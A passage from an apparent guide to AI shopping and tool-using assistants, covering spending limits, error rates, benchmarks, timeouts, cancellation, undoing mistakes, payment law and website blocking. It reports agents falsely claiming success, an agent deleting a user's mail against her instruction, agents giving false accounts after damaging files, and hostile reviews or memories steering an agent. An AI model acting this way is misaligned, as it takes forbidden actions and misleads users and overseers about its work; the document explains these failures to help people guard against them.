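| Order a £200 hamper | The host sets a £40 maximum that the supermarket enforces | The user gets up to £40 of the wrong groceries |
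| Change the delivery address | The supermarket accepts only saved addresses from the assistant | A genuine delivery to Priya's flat needs the user's help |
| Move the order to another shop | The browser blocks sites outside the task | Hostile reviews on the supermarket's own site still reach the model |
| Pay without the user | The user pays on the supermarket's page | The user doesn't notice a changed item |

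The host has to take the £40 limit from the user's request and keep it out of the model's control. If the model supplied the limit itself, the text that led it to buy the hamper could also lead it to raise the limit.

An agent that acts on other people's claims will sometimes act on a false one, and better training won't remove that risk completely. For a small, well-defined purchase, limits on the agent can still keep the damage to the wrong items in the basket and perhaps a leaked paragraph. Limits work much less well for a request such as "deal with my email", because the agent needs to read everything, write to many people and act on what they tell it. Almost any limit that would stop an attacker would also stop something the user wanted.

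## Checking that the task was done correctly

The wrong groceries can also arrive without an attack. The model may misread Priya's recipe, choose the wrong butter or stop after nine of the 12 ingredients, and its final message may still be "Your order is placed." A user who reads only that message can't tell whether the order is right. The assistant or the user can find out by checking the supermarket's own records.

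### Seven kinds of honest mistake

| Mistake | Example in the grocery order | What the final message might be |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood request | The assistant uses an older recipe that Priya sent last year | "I've ordered the ingredients for Priya's recipe." |
| Wrong tool | It saves a shopping list instead of filling a basket | "All 12 ingredients are on your list." |
| Wrong argument | It supplies the code for a 10 g sachet of flour | "I've ordered flour, eggs, butter and the rest." |
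| Stale information | It repeats a total from before a price change | "Your total is £38.20." |
| Partial completion | It orders nine ingredients and stops | "I've ordered the ingredients." |
| Duplicated action | It checks out twice | "Your order is placed", with one order number |
| False report of success | The checkout fails and it doesn't notice | "Your order is placed." |

Apart from the shopping list, none of these messages would strike the user as odd. Most would do equally well after a perfect order.

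*MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent chose the wrong tool and gave it a wrong argument. A user asked the agent to explain the user's condition to a supervisor, Song Ke, and request leave. The agent could have looked up Song Ke in Lark, a workplace messaging app, but it used a different app, WeCom, and wrote to a recipient it had made up. In another case, a calendar tool needed the internal ID of a colleague, Zhao. Weaker models often skipped the tool that finds the ID and supplied her phone number or an invented ID.

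AutomationBench, a test from Zapier, which sells software for connecting apps, deliberately includes outdated information to catch agents that use it. In an example on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, a spreadsheet has two exchange rates for the euro, $1.10 from 10 January and $1.30 from 25 January. An agent that uses the older rate values a €120,000 deal at $132,000 instead of $156,000. The simulated company also has three deals, with Meridian Corp, Meridian Solutions and Meridian Corporation, and the agent fails if it updates the wrong deal.

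*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) found that models given a list of 12 emails often dealt with only some of them and then wrote a summary as if they had finished. Claude Opus falsely reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. These figures are for last spring's models on very hard tasks. Anthropic reported in September that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier Anthropic models to claim falsely that it had completed a task.

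Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a customer who asks for a quiet hotel room, away from the lifts. The agent finds the booking and replies that it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty. The customer learns this at check-in, just as the grocery user would learn on Saturday evening that no delivery was coming.

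### Eight calls in a row

If each call succeeds with probability p, the calls fail independently and nobody corrects anything, all n calls succeed with probability pⁿ. For the eight supermarket calls this gives:

| Success per call | Success of the whole order | Failed orders in a year of weekly shopping |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | About 4 |
| 98% | 85% | About 8 |
| 95% | 66% | About 17 |

The agent would need to succeed on about 98.7% of its calls to get nine out of ten orders right. An error rate that seems negligible for one product search is therefore noticeable over a whole order.

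Real agents can do better than the formula because they notice some errors and try again. Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of calls, notices half of its failures and retries each of those once, with the same 95% chance. The success rate per call rises to about 97.4%, and the success rate for the whole order rises from 66% to about 81%. The model retries only the failures it notices, so it won't retry a call with a wrong product code if the server accepts the code.

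They can also do worse, because a success rate measured on single calls may not hold late in a long task. Wang and colleagues found that agents lost track of their initial constraints as tool results piled up, and the £40 limit is one such constraint. A plan can also be wrong even when every call succeeds, as with Priya's older recipe.

Errors are also correlated. If most failures fall on a few difficult orders, more orders come out perfect than the formula predicts for the same average success rate per call. But retries help less, because whatever misled the model the first time is still there. An agent that mistook "unsalted butter" for a brand name would probably do so again.

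Longer tasks are harder in practice. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on tasks built from live MCP servers. On average, the models completed 39% of tasks that needed a chain of one or two tools, 23% of those that needed three or four, and 13% of those that needed five or more. Some of the models were weak, so these averages are better evidence of the trend than of how well a current assistant would handle a grocery task.

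### When the checkout times out

Suppose the assistant calls `check_out` and no reply comes. The host knows only that it has waited too long, and at least four things could have happened:

| What happened | Does an order exist? | What a blind retry does |
|---|---|---|
| The request never reached the supermarket | No | Places the order |
| The supermarket refused it and the reply was lost | No | Probably gets refused again |
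| The supermarket took the order and the reply was lost | Yes | May buy the groceries twice |
| The supermarket is still processing the payment | Not yet | May buy the groceries twice |

After a checkout times out, retrying without checking whether the order went through can result in a double purchase. Giving up can too, because the user may then order the same food elsewhere. If one checkout in a hundred timed out and half of those orders had gone through, then in every thousand orders, always retrying would cause five double purchases, while never retrying would leave five users without their groceries.

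If the supermarket offers a tool for reading orders, the simplest remedy is for the assistant to check whether an order exists for this basket before acting. A single check isn't quite enough, because in the fourth case the order may appear half a minute later.

A second remedy is a unique request key, which programmers call an idempotency key. The host creates the key before the first attempt and sends the same one with every retry:

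```json
{
  "name": "check_out",
  "arguments": {
    "basket_id": "bsk_a1b2c3",
    "approved_total": "39.70",
    "request_key": "7f0c2e9a-order-1"
  }
}
```

The server records the key together with the result. If the same key arrives again, the server finds the record and doesn't charge for the purchase twice. MCP's own request ID can't serve as the key, because it changes with every attempt. The model shouldn't generate the key either, since it might generate a different one for the retry.

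Chrome for Developers' *Build your user's agentic workflows with WebMCP tools* (2026) recommends such keys for tools on web pages. It advises developers to tie the key to the exact details of the order and to reject duplicates. If the server replies only "Duplicate request", though, the model may tell the user that the order failed. Replying "You have already placed this order, number 58213" prevents both a second order and a false report of failure. The server also shouldn't treat identical contents alone as proof of a duplicate, because someone baking for a party may want the same order twice.

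The basket's handle also protects against a double purchase if the server checks it, but only while the agent keeps the same basket. If the agent starts again after the timeout, the new basket has a new handle, and both orders look normal to the supermarket.

Put together, the remedies give the host a fixed routine after a timeout:

1. Keep the same basket, and don't let the model create another.
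2. Look for an order from this basket.
3. If there is one, report it to the user as placed.
4. If there is none, wait a little and look again.
5. If there is still none, retry with the same key, provided the supermarket supports keys.
6. If it doesn't, tell the user what is uncertain and let them decide.

The host should run this routine rather than leave it to the model, which may skip it to finish sooner. A demonstration that always gets a prompt reply never runs this code, but developers can test it deliberately. Chrome for Developers suggests running sequences in which the application times out or receives the same key twice.

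### What agents score on current tests

How a benchmark decides whether the agent succeeded affects what its score means. The easiest method is to compare the agent's final answer with an expected one, as MCP-Atlas does. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 1,000 tasks on 36 real MCP servers, and that people checked the tasks by hand. Scale AI, the data company that runs it, splits each expected answer into separate claims. A judging model then scores how many of them the agent's answer contains, and 75% is enough to pass. If each of the 12 ingredients were a claim, an order with nine of them would pass.

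An expected answer also becomes wrong when the data behind it changes. An earlier benchmark, MCP-Universe, therefore looked up some of the correct answers at the time of the test. Kamiński and colleagues check whether the agent's calls had the required effects instead of grading its answers. When people reviewed 750 of their results, the reference answer was fully correct in only 79%, so grading the answers would have penalised about one good run in five.

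Other benchmarks inspect the records the agent leaves behind. ThinkingBox-Bench, which Microsoft built with the data company Toloka, starts fresh MCP servers for every attempt and compares their final contents with the expected ones. In the hotel example, the preference must be in the booking, whatever the agent told the customer. AutomationBench does the same with 47 simulated apps, though the agent reaches them through ordinary web interfaces instead of MCP. It also checks for actions the agent shouldn't have taken, such as emailing the wrong team. Toolathlon uses scripts to check 108 tasks across 32 applications.

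| Benchmark | What counts as success | Earlier best | Latest best |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | At least 75% of the expected claims are in the answer | 62.3% | 88.1% |
| Toolathlon | Scripts find the right files and changes | 38.6% | 80.6% |
| AutomationBench | Every check on the final data passes | 9.9% | 43% to 68%, depending on the field |
| ThinkingBox-Bench | The final records are right | None | 65.4% |
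| DynamicMCPBench | The required effects occur in all three attempts | None | 51% |

Benchmark scores have risen steeply. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, 2026) reported a best score of 38.6% on Toolathlon, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 80.6% on a revised version of the tasks. On AutomationBench, the best model scored 9.9% in April. By early December, Gemini 4 Neon had reached 68% in both marketing and operations, and the lowest of the six leading scores was GPT-6.2 Astra's 43.3% in human resources.

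Some of the improvement comes from changes to the test rather than better models. In April, Scale AI changed its judging model, allowed retries after temporary tool errors and raised the limit on calls. These changes raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 62.3% to 69.8%, which is over a quarter of the rise in the table. The ThinkingBox-Bench score is from GPT-5.4, so current models would probably do better.

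DynamicMCPBench may be too strict. It replays recorded results so that every model is tested under the same conditions, and an agent that takes steps nobody recorded gets an error. Human reviewers agreed with about 95% of the passes but with only 74% of all verdicts, so some attempts marked as failures were probably successes. Removing 104 tasks with inconsistent references raised every model's score by about six points.

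The benchmarks also differ on why agents fail. In Microsoft's test, 77.5% of failed runs involved a tool error or an unsuccessful look-up from which the agent didn't recover. Another 12.1% made the wrong change, and 2.5% never attempted the change. Only 7.9% failed because of the reply to the customer. On MCP-Atlas, the most common failure was not calling any tool (36.0%), followed by stopping early (25.8%) and supplying wrong arguments (14.2%). These are averages across models, including some much weaker than today's, and a current assistant probably wouldn't neglect to call its tools. Microsoft advises developers to interpret every result, change the plan after a failed action, and verify the records before reporting success. That advice seems more durable than the percentages.

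### Success once and success every time

Most scores are averages over single attempts, often written pass@1. Two other measures use k attempts at the same task. Pass@k is the share of tasks the agent completes at least once, and pass^k is the share it completes every time. If attempts were independent and all tasks equally hard, pass@k would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k would be pᵏ. The measured results are very different:

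| Model and test | Single attempt | At least once: predicted | At least once: measured | Every time: predicted | Every time: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, Toolathlon, 3 attempts | 77.8% | 99% | 81.5% | 47% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4, ThinkingBox-Bench, 20 attempts | 65.4% | Almost 100% | 91.1% | 0.02% | 25.3% |

Fable 5.1 got the same result on most tasks each time it tried them. Retrying a failed task barely helped, but a task that worked once would usually work again. GPT-5.4 was less predictable. Of the 507 tasks, it passed 128 on every attempt, failed 45 on every attempt, and had mixed results on the other 334, about two thirds.

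Two models with the same average success rate can differ in how consistently they succeed. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 both completed about 38% of single attempts on Microsoft's test. Kimi completed 84.2% of the tasks at least once but only 3.2% every time, while Opus completed 70.0% at least once and 13.8% every time. A programmer who can run a task five times and keep the best result might prefer Kimi, but someone ordering groceries would be better off with Opus, because each attempt spends money.

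For a weekly order, the relevant measure is repeated success. A relative who sets up the assistant and watches it fill one basket correctly has seen that it can do the task, but would need to watch several orders to learn whether it does so reliably.

### Expert tests and everyday requests

Benchmark designers usually want one correct outcome per task, so they write precise requests. Scale AI, for example, requires each MCP-Atlas task to be unambiguous. But ordinary users leave things out. Someone who asks for "the ingredients for Priya's recipe" hasn't said which recipe, how many people will eat the cake or whether there is already flour in the cupboard.

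Agents are less reliable when requests are ambiguous. CAR-bench scores ordinary and ambiguous requests separately and counts a task as passed only if the agent succeeds in all three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80% on ordinary requests and 46% on ambiguous ones, while GPT-5 scored 66% and 36%.

Wang and colleagues deliberately made their 173 requests vague by removing whatever a person would normally omit, such as a colleague's user ID, as long as the agent could find it in the simulated apps. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, got 38.7% of the intermediate steps right on average but scored above 80% on only about a tenth of the tasks. An agent can therefore get a fair number of steps right and still finish very few tasks, though newer models would do better.

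Shepard and Salimans wrote a set of simple tasks with explicit instructions, and even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 97% on them, compared with 1.5% on the main test. When the researchers supplied hints about which functions to use, small models also scored roughly 80% to 100% on the difficult tasks. The models could usually carry out a clear instruction, but they had trouble working out what to do and where the information was.

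The assistant can look up some missing details in the user's accounts, but it has to ask for those that only the user knows. AutomationBench doesn't allow questions. Microsoft's test is closer to a consumer assistant, with a simulated customer who supplies the booking reference when the agent requests it. Chrome for Developers advises websites to design tools so that the agent can ask for a missing detail ("Which day next week?") instead of assuming one. For Priya's recipe, asking about the number of cakes at the start may avoid a correction after the order.

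### How the number and wording of tools affect the choice

In most of these tests, the agent has a short list of tools that includes the ones it needs. MCP-Atlas gives it between 10 and 25 tools. Kamiński and colleagues also ran their tasks with the necessary tools placed in a catalogue of 1,168, and accuracy fell by 16 to 23 percentage points. That is a larger drop than Jia and colleagues measured with 158 desktop tools.

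Smaller reductions in the number of tools have less consistent effects. Wang and colleagues compared five models on two measures, with all the available tools and with only those from the relevant servers. The shorter list improved seven of the ten scores and lowered three. GPT-5 gained the most on one measure, the share of actions that had the right effect, which rose from 29.3% to 46.2%, but it lost about half a point on the other.

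Shepard and Salimans's results help separate the effect of the number of tools from the effect of how developers present them. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 9.6% of the tasks with raw web interfaces, 12.8% with Zapier's more readable versions of the same functions, and 14.3% with only the Zapier tools each task needed. The better presentation helped more than the shorter list, though in the last condition the model also didn't have to search for tools.

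Unused tools make requests larger because the host normally sends their descriptions every time. Kearns reports that a GitHub server with 40 tools added 10 to 15 kilobytes to each request. Removing the unused tools saved 8 to 12 kilobytes without changing what the agent did.

Kamiński and colleagues cite a study by Hasan and others in which 97% of MCP tool descriptions had at least one defect. But more detailed descriptions don't always help. When Wang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 more detailed notes on the tools and their arguments, its score rose from 27.7% to 33.0% on tasks in Lark but fell from 31.3% to 28.1% on tasks in Rednote, a social media app. The effect probably depends on whether poor wording was causing the model's errors.

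For developers of web tools, Chrome for Developers (2026) has published advice that applies equally well to MCP servers:

- Give each tool one function, and avoid tools that overlap.
- Choose names that distinguish doing something from starting it. `create-event` should create the event at once, while `start-event-creation-process` should open a form.
- Describe what the tool does, instead of listing what it shouldn't do.
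- Accept what the user would say. If the user wants delivery from "11:00 to 15:00", the tool should take that text and not make the model calculate a duration.
- Use meaningful values, such as `shipping="Express"` instead of `shipping_id=1`.
- Check arguments strictly in the code, and return errors that explain how to correct them.
- Update the page once the action is complete, so that the agent can confirm it.

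The advice comes without measurements, but several points apply to the failures above. The point about tool names could prevent a false report of success. If a supermarket's `check_out` tool only opens the payment page, the model may reasonably report that it has bought the groceries. Naming the tool `open_checkout_page` would make that mistake much less likely.

### Reading the order back

Checking starts before the first call, because an assistant can't verify a goal that nobody has stated clearly. The host can turn the user's sentence into a short list of conditions:

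| Part of the request | Condition to check | Best checked by |
|---|---|---|
| The ingredients for Priya's recipe | Every ingredient has a product, in a large enough quantity | The model, with the user judging substitutes |
| From the usual supermarket | The order is in the connected account | The host's code |
| Under £40 | The amount charged, including delivery, is below £40 | The host's code |
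| Implied: one order | Exactly one new order exists since the task began | The host's code |
| Implied: nothing else | There are no extra products or subscriptions | The host's code and the model |

The last two conditions are easy to forget because the user would never think to say them. Without them, the assistant would count two identical orders as a success.

After the checkout, the assistant should retrieve the stored order from the supermarket, with its products, total, address and delivery time. The reply to `check_out` shows only what the server reported at that moment, and the model's own account of the task may be wrong. If the connector has no tool for retrieving orders, the assistant can open the orders page on the website or find the confirmation email.

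Reading orders requires a permission that the narrow supermarket connection didn't include. Granting permission only to read orders seems worthwhile for a regular shopper, although it reveals the household's past purchases. A user who pays on the supermarket's own page and checks the confirmation there doesn't need to grant this permission.

The host then compares the stored order with the original request and Priya's email, because comparing it with the basket or the model's list of ingredients would miss any mistake the model made while writing that list. Code should check the total and the number of orders, but matching "two sticks of butter" to a 250 g pack needs a model's judgement. A second model that sees the recipe and the order, but not the first model's reasoning, is less likely to repeat the same misreading, though it may share some of the first model's weaknesses.

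Finally, the assistant should show the user what it found and where it found it:

> **Order 58213 is placed: 12 items for £39.70**
>
> Read from your supermarket account at 14:06
>
> Your limit was £40. The total includes £1.50 for delivery.
>
> Saturday, 18:00 to 19:00, to your home address
>
> Recipe: Priya's email of 3 December, "Birthday cake"
>
> Changed: margarine instead of butter, which is out of stock
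>
> [Open the order at the supermarket] [Something is wrong]

The line about the email lets the user catch a misunderstood request, which looking up the order at the supermarket can't reveal. If the assistant ordered ingredients for Priya's cake recipe from last year when the user wanted the soup, the order would still meet every other condition in the table.

The message should be just as specific when the check fails:

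> **I couldn't confirm your order**
>
> The supermarket didn't reply when I tried to pay. I found no order in your account at 14:06 or 14:08, and I haven't tried again.
>
> [Check again] [Open my supermarket orders]

Many people would find this less satisfying than "Your order is placed", and a company that judges its assistant by how pleased users are at the end of a chat may be tempted to soften it. But it keeps users from ordering twice or running out of food.

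A confirmed order can still change after the assistant has reported success. If the supermarket runs out of eggs on Saturday morning, it may send a substitute or nothing at all. If the eggs are for a birthday cake, the assistant should check the order again before the delivery, while there is still time to buy eggs somewhere else.

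## Stopping, undoing and answering for a wrong action

Sooner or later an assistant will buy the wrong thing, write to the wrong person or delete something the user wanted. The procedure afterwards is much the same for a mailbox, a shopping account or a folder of photos:

1. Stop the run with the assistant's stop button, or quit the app or the browser it controls. Don't rely on typing "stop" into the chat.
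2. Find out what the assistant did from the service's own records, such as the orders page or the sent folder. Save the chat as well.
3. Revoke its access at both the assistant and the service.
4. Undo by hand whatever the service still allows.
5. Report the mistake to the service and the assistant's maker, and to the bank or card company if money has gone.

A deadline can change the order of these steps. If the supermarket accepts changes only until midnight, or the mail service can recall a message for only 30 seconds, the fourth step comes first. It's unwise to ask the assistant to repair the damage before someone has checked the records, because it may repeat the mistake and leave the user with two sets of changes to sort out.

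### Why pressing stop may not stop a call

The stop button ends the loop in the host, so the model can't choose another action, but it has no direct effect on the supermarket's computers. Pressing it while the assistant is looking for butter stops the order from going any further. If the client has already sent `check_out`, though, the supermarket may still take the payment.

MCP has an optional message for cancelling a request in progress. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) specifies that the client should send it as a notification, a JSON-RPC message that gets no reply. Sending it therefore gives the host no indication of whether the server stopped in time, ignored the message or had already finished.

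Some calls run much longer. The Agentic AI Foundation gives browser automation, video conversion and multi-step agent workflows as examples. With the Tasks extension, an optional addition to the protocol, a server can immediately return a task ID for such a call and keep working. The client checks on the task with `tasks/get`. Closing the chat doesn't stop the work, because it runs on the server.

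To end it, the client can send `tasks/cancel`. According to a June draft of Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the server must acknowledge this request but doesn't have to stop. Suppose the supermarket runs its checkout as a task, and the user presses stop just after approving the payment. The server acknowledges the cancellation, and a few seconds later `tasks/get` returns this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
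  "id": 12,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "taskId": "786512e2-checkout",
    "status": "completed",
    "createdAt": "2026-12-04T14:05:10Z",
    "lastUpdatedAt": "2026-12-04T14:05:19Z",
    "ttlMs": 3600000,
    "result": {
      "content": [
        { "type": "text", "text": "Order 58213 placed. Charged £39.70." }
      ],
      "isError": false
    }
  }
}
```

The user has bought the groceries, so an assistant that displayed "Cancelled" when the acknowledgement arrived would have misinformed them. A tool that ran and reported an error also ends with the status `completed`, and only `isError` and the text distinguish it from a tool that succeeded.

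The draft lets the client delete everything it holds about a task as soon as it sends the cancel request. That's harmless for a video conversion but a bad idea for a purchase. The client can't ask for a list of its tasks later, because the Model Context Protocol maintainers considered that request unsafe without sessions and removed it. A host should therefore keep the task's ID, continue checking until the task reaches a final status, and display "Stopping" until then.

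### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote on X that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had started deleting mail from her inbox. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw as running continuously on the user's own device or in the cloud and taking instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp.

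Yue had asked her AI assistant to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed, but it deleted messages anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it.

By her account, the agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but the real one was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the host shortens a long conversation to fit the model's input. The shortened version left out her instruction, so even a model better at following instructions couldn't have followed it. A rule enforced by the host would still have applied.

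A user who can start a task from a phone also needs to be able to stop it from there, with a control that cuts off the agent's tools without going through the model.

### What happened in 290 cases of file damage

Other people have reported problems similar to Yue's. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US database of software vulnerabilities. In total, 158 reports described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work.

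They examined the consequences in the 207 reports of harm or attacks. The percentages leave out reports that didn't give the relevant information:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How did the agent react? | 68% carried on as if nothing had happened, 21% apologised, 11% gave a false account |
| When did the user notice? | 83% immediately, 10% later, 8% not at all |
| Could the user recover the data? | 31% easily, 29% with considerable effort, 40% only partly or not at all |

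Inadequate user review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, users had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear (some reports involved both). For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets everything in the script run. Instructions in the chat were also unreliable. The model ignored an instruction in 38 reports, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of the conversation, as Yue's did.

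These reports can't show how often agents damage files. Someone who loses a whole drive is more likely to post about it than someone who restores a file in a minute, so 40% probably overstates how often the loss is permanent. The reports also concern coding agents, whose users are mostly technical and often give them command-line access, whereas a grocery assistant with two connectors can't erase a drive.

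The behaviour around a mistake carries over to non-technical users. The agent often doesn't notice its mistake, an instruction can disappear, and people stop reading prompts they can't interpret. Recovery may well be harder for these users because many have no backup of their photos, whereas a programmer can restore yesterday's code with one command.

### Checking the records and cutting off access

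The host's log of tool calls shows what the client sent, and the service's history shows the final state. For mail, this means the sent folder, the bin and any new forwarding rules. For shopping, it means orders, saved addresses and subscriptions.

If the two records disagree, the companies' engineers may have to find out why. The July release standardized the names of trace identifiers, which engineers can use to follow a call from the host to the server and any systems the server uses. A user won't read a trace, but an assistant could include the trace identifier in an error report.

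Revoking access prevents new actions but doesn't reverse old ones. For example, removing the supermarket connector doesn't cancel an order the assistant has already placed. An access token the service has already issued may still work for a few minutes, until it expires. If the assistant used the website through the user's browser, there may be no connector to remove, and the user should sign out of the supermarket on all devices. If a password or key has leaked, the user has to change it.

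Scheduled tasks and saved memories also need checking because they can outlast the chat. Wang, Ba and colleagues warn that harmful text in an OpenClaw agent's long-term memory can keep influencing the agent after the original source is gone. A user who deletes a hostile email but not the memory saved from it may have the same problem again.

### Making actions reversible

Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that gives agents more room to make mistakes. It has three parts:

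- Staging holds every change apart from the real files until the user commits it. The agent sees its changes as if they were real, but it can't commit them itself.
- Snapshots save the state after each command. The agent gets a list of the files that changed and can go back to an earlier state.
- Progressive permission asks the user when the agent tries to open a sensitive file. Staging can't help with this, because nobody can make an agent unread a password.

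Researchers tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documents. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user in the eleventh. With it, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it accepted the changes as normal, but the real files were still intact. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS reduced the average number of prompts per task from 0.9 to 0.4, and the success rate was 99%, compared with 98% without it.

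A program answered the prompts in these tests, so the results don't show whether people would have rejected the other three changes. Judging by the permission experiments, many people probably wouldn't have rejected them.

 

YoloFS works only for files on Linux, but mail and shopping services can use the same ideas:

| Action | Can the user undo it? | How to leave more room for correction |
|---|---|---|
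| Write a draft | Yes, by deleting it | Nothing more is needed |
| Delete to a bin | Yes, until the service empties the bin | Withhold permanent deletion from the agent |
| Send a message | Rarely, once it has left the outbox | Save a draft, or hold the message for ten minutes |
| Pay | Sometimes, if the seller cancels or refunds | Fill the basket and leave payment to the user |
| Publish a post | Only partly, because others may have copied it | Schedule it, or show a private preview first |

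An online supermarket basket already works as staging, since nothing is ordered until checkout. A delay is a weaker safeguard, because holding an email for ten minutes helps only if the user gets a notice and looks at it in time. A snapshot can restore data but can't reverse the effects of a change. For example, an assistant can restore a deleted calendar event, but the guests may already have received a cancellation.

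MCP has no general undo request. To let an assistant reverse an order, the supermarket's developers have to provide a tool such as `cancel_order` and state how long after ordering it can be used.

### Who pays for a wrong purchase

When the assistant orders the wrong groceries, the supermarket has usually delivered the order its server received, so the user bears the loss at first and has to recover it from someone else.

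Payment law mainly protects people from payments they didn't authorise. In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and bank transfers. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that another person starts without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that the person is no longer authorised. For US credit cards, Regulation Z limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use by someone with actual, implied or apparent authority doesn't count as unauthorised.

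Both US rules refer to a person, so how they apply to software is debatable. A bank could treat the assistant as a tool the user paid with, or as someone the user let into the account. Neither view helps a user who gave the assistant permission to pay. US credit card holders can also dispute charges for goods that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. This covers a user who receives six bags of flour after ordering one, but not a user whose assistant mistakenly ordered six.

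In the United Kingdom, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 treat a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it. Someone who approved the charge in their banking app has consented, even if the basket contained the wrong items. Under consumer regulations from 2013, UK shoppers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery, whatever caused the mistake. Food that spoils quickly, such as eggs, is exempt, but flour might qualify.

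The other possible claim is against the assistant's maker. The maker's terms of service may limit what it will repay, and they may differ between countries. Before allowing an assistant to pay, a user or helper should read the terms on purchases and liability and keep a copy. In the UK, a paying subscriber might also argue that the company failed to provide its service with reasonable care and skill, as the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires. It is uncertain whether misreading a recipe would fall below that standard.

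Payment protocols for agents can at least supply evidence. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as first published in September 2025, records consent in digitally signed documents called mandates. An intent mandate sets conditions for a purchase the agent may make later, such as a maximum price. A cart mandate records the exact items and price the user approved, and a payment mandate shows the bank or card network that an agent was involved.

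If the user set a £40 limit in an intent mandate and was charged £61.40, the mismatch is easy to prove. But a signed cart with the wrong cake ingredients helps the supermarket, because it proves that the user approved them, and no mandate records whether the model interpreted Priya's email correctly.

### Whether a website can refuse the agent

A shop may not want an AI agent on its site, even when a customer sent it. The leading US case is Amazon v. Perplexity. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop on Amazon in the user's session. On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer demanded that Perplexity stop, accusing it of refusing to operate transparently and of entering Amazon's websites covertly (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*).

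Amazon then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. A federal district court in California barred Comet's assistant from the store while the case continued. On 4 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, lifted that injunction and sent the case back to the district court (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

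The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's computer. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, but only the browser contacts Amazon. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity doesn't access it. The judges also noted that Amazon's reading of the law could expose users to criminal liability.

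On 10 September the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep Comet out, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). But the August ruling only interprets "access" under two anti-hacking laws and leaves other claims open. Wilson Sonsini advises makers of agents not to connect their own systems directly to the websites their tools use. A cloud browser connects to websites from its maker's machines, so the ruling may not protect it.

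Amazon has since turned to contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, which also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had just blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon's store from it. Muse users saw a message that unauthorised agents violate the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed".

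Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods.

The August ruling doesn't require US websites to let agents in, so they can still try to block them. It only weakens one type of legal claim against companies whose assistants work like Comet. It left open whether a shop can enforce its terms against the agent's maker, and it doesn't bind courts in the UK or the EU.

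If a shop blocks the assistant, the safest response is for the user to finish the order by hand. The user has agreed to the shop's terms, so an assistant that disguises itself to get past the block could put the user's account at risk. A connector that the shop provides avoids most of this problem.

### Putting a wrong supermarket order right

Suppose a user in the UK has let the supermarket connector place orders and pressed "Always allow" for the checkout. On Friday afternoon they ask the assistant to buy the ingredients for Priya's cake for under £40. The assistant misreads the recipe, buys enough for three cakes and reports an order for £61.40. It is now setting up the same order to repeat every week.

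The user presses stop, which may prevent the weekly order but can't affect the first one. They take a screenshot of the chat, including the £40 limit, and open the supermarket's website. It lists one order, number 58213, for delivery on Saturday at 18:00, with changes allowed until midnight. The assistant had saved the weekly order before it stopped.

Because of the deadline, the user changes the orders before removing the connector. They delete the weekly order and reduce the quantities in the first one, which brings the total to £38.90. Then they remove the connector in the assistant and on the supermarket's page for connected apps. The mail connector could only read messages, so there are no sent messages to check. The supermarket may take a few days to release the difference on the card.

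If the user had noticed on Sunday, they would already have had enough eggs and butter for three cakes, and a weaker case for a refund. The supermarket never received the £40 limit, and the bank would probably treat the payment as authorised. The supermarket might refund unopened flour. To recover the rest of the overspend, the user could send the assistant's maker the screenshot, the order number and the time, and ask it to cover the difference. When they reconnect the assistant to the supermarket, they should not give it permission to place orders.
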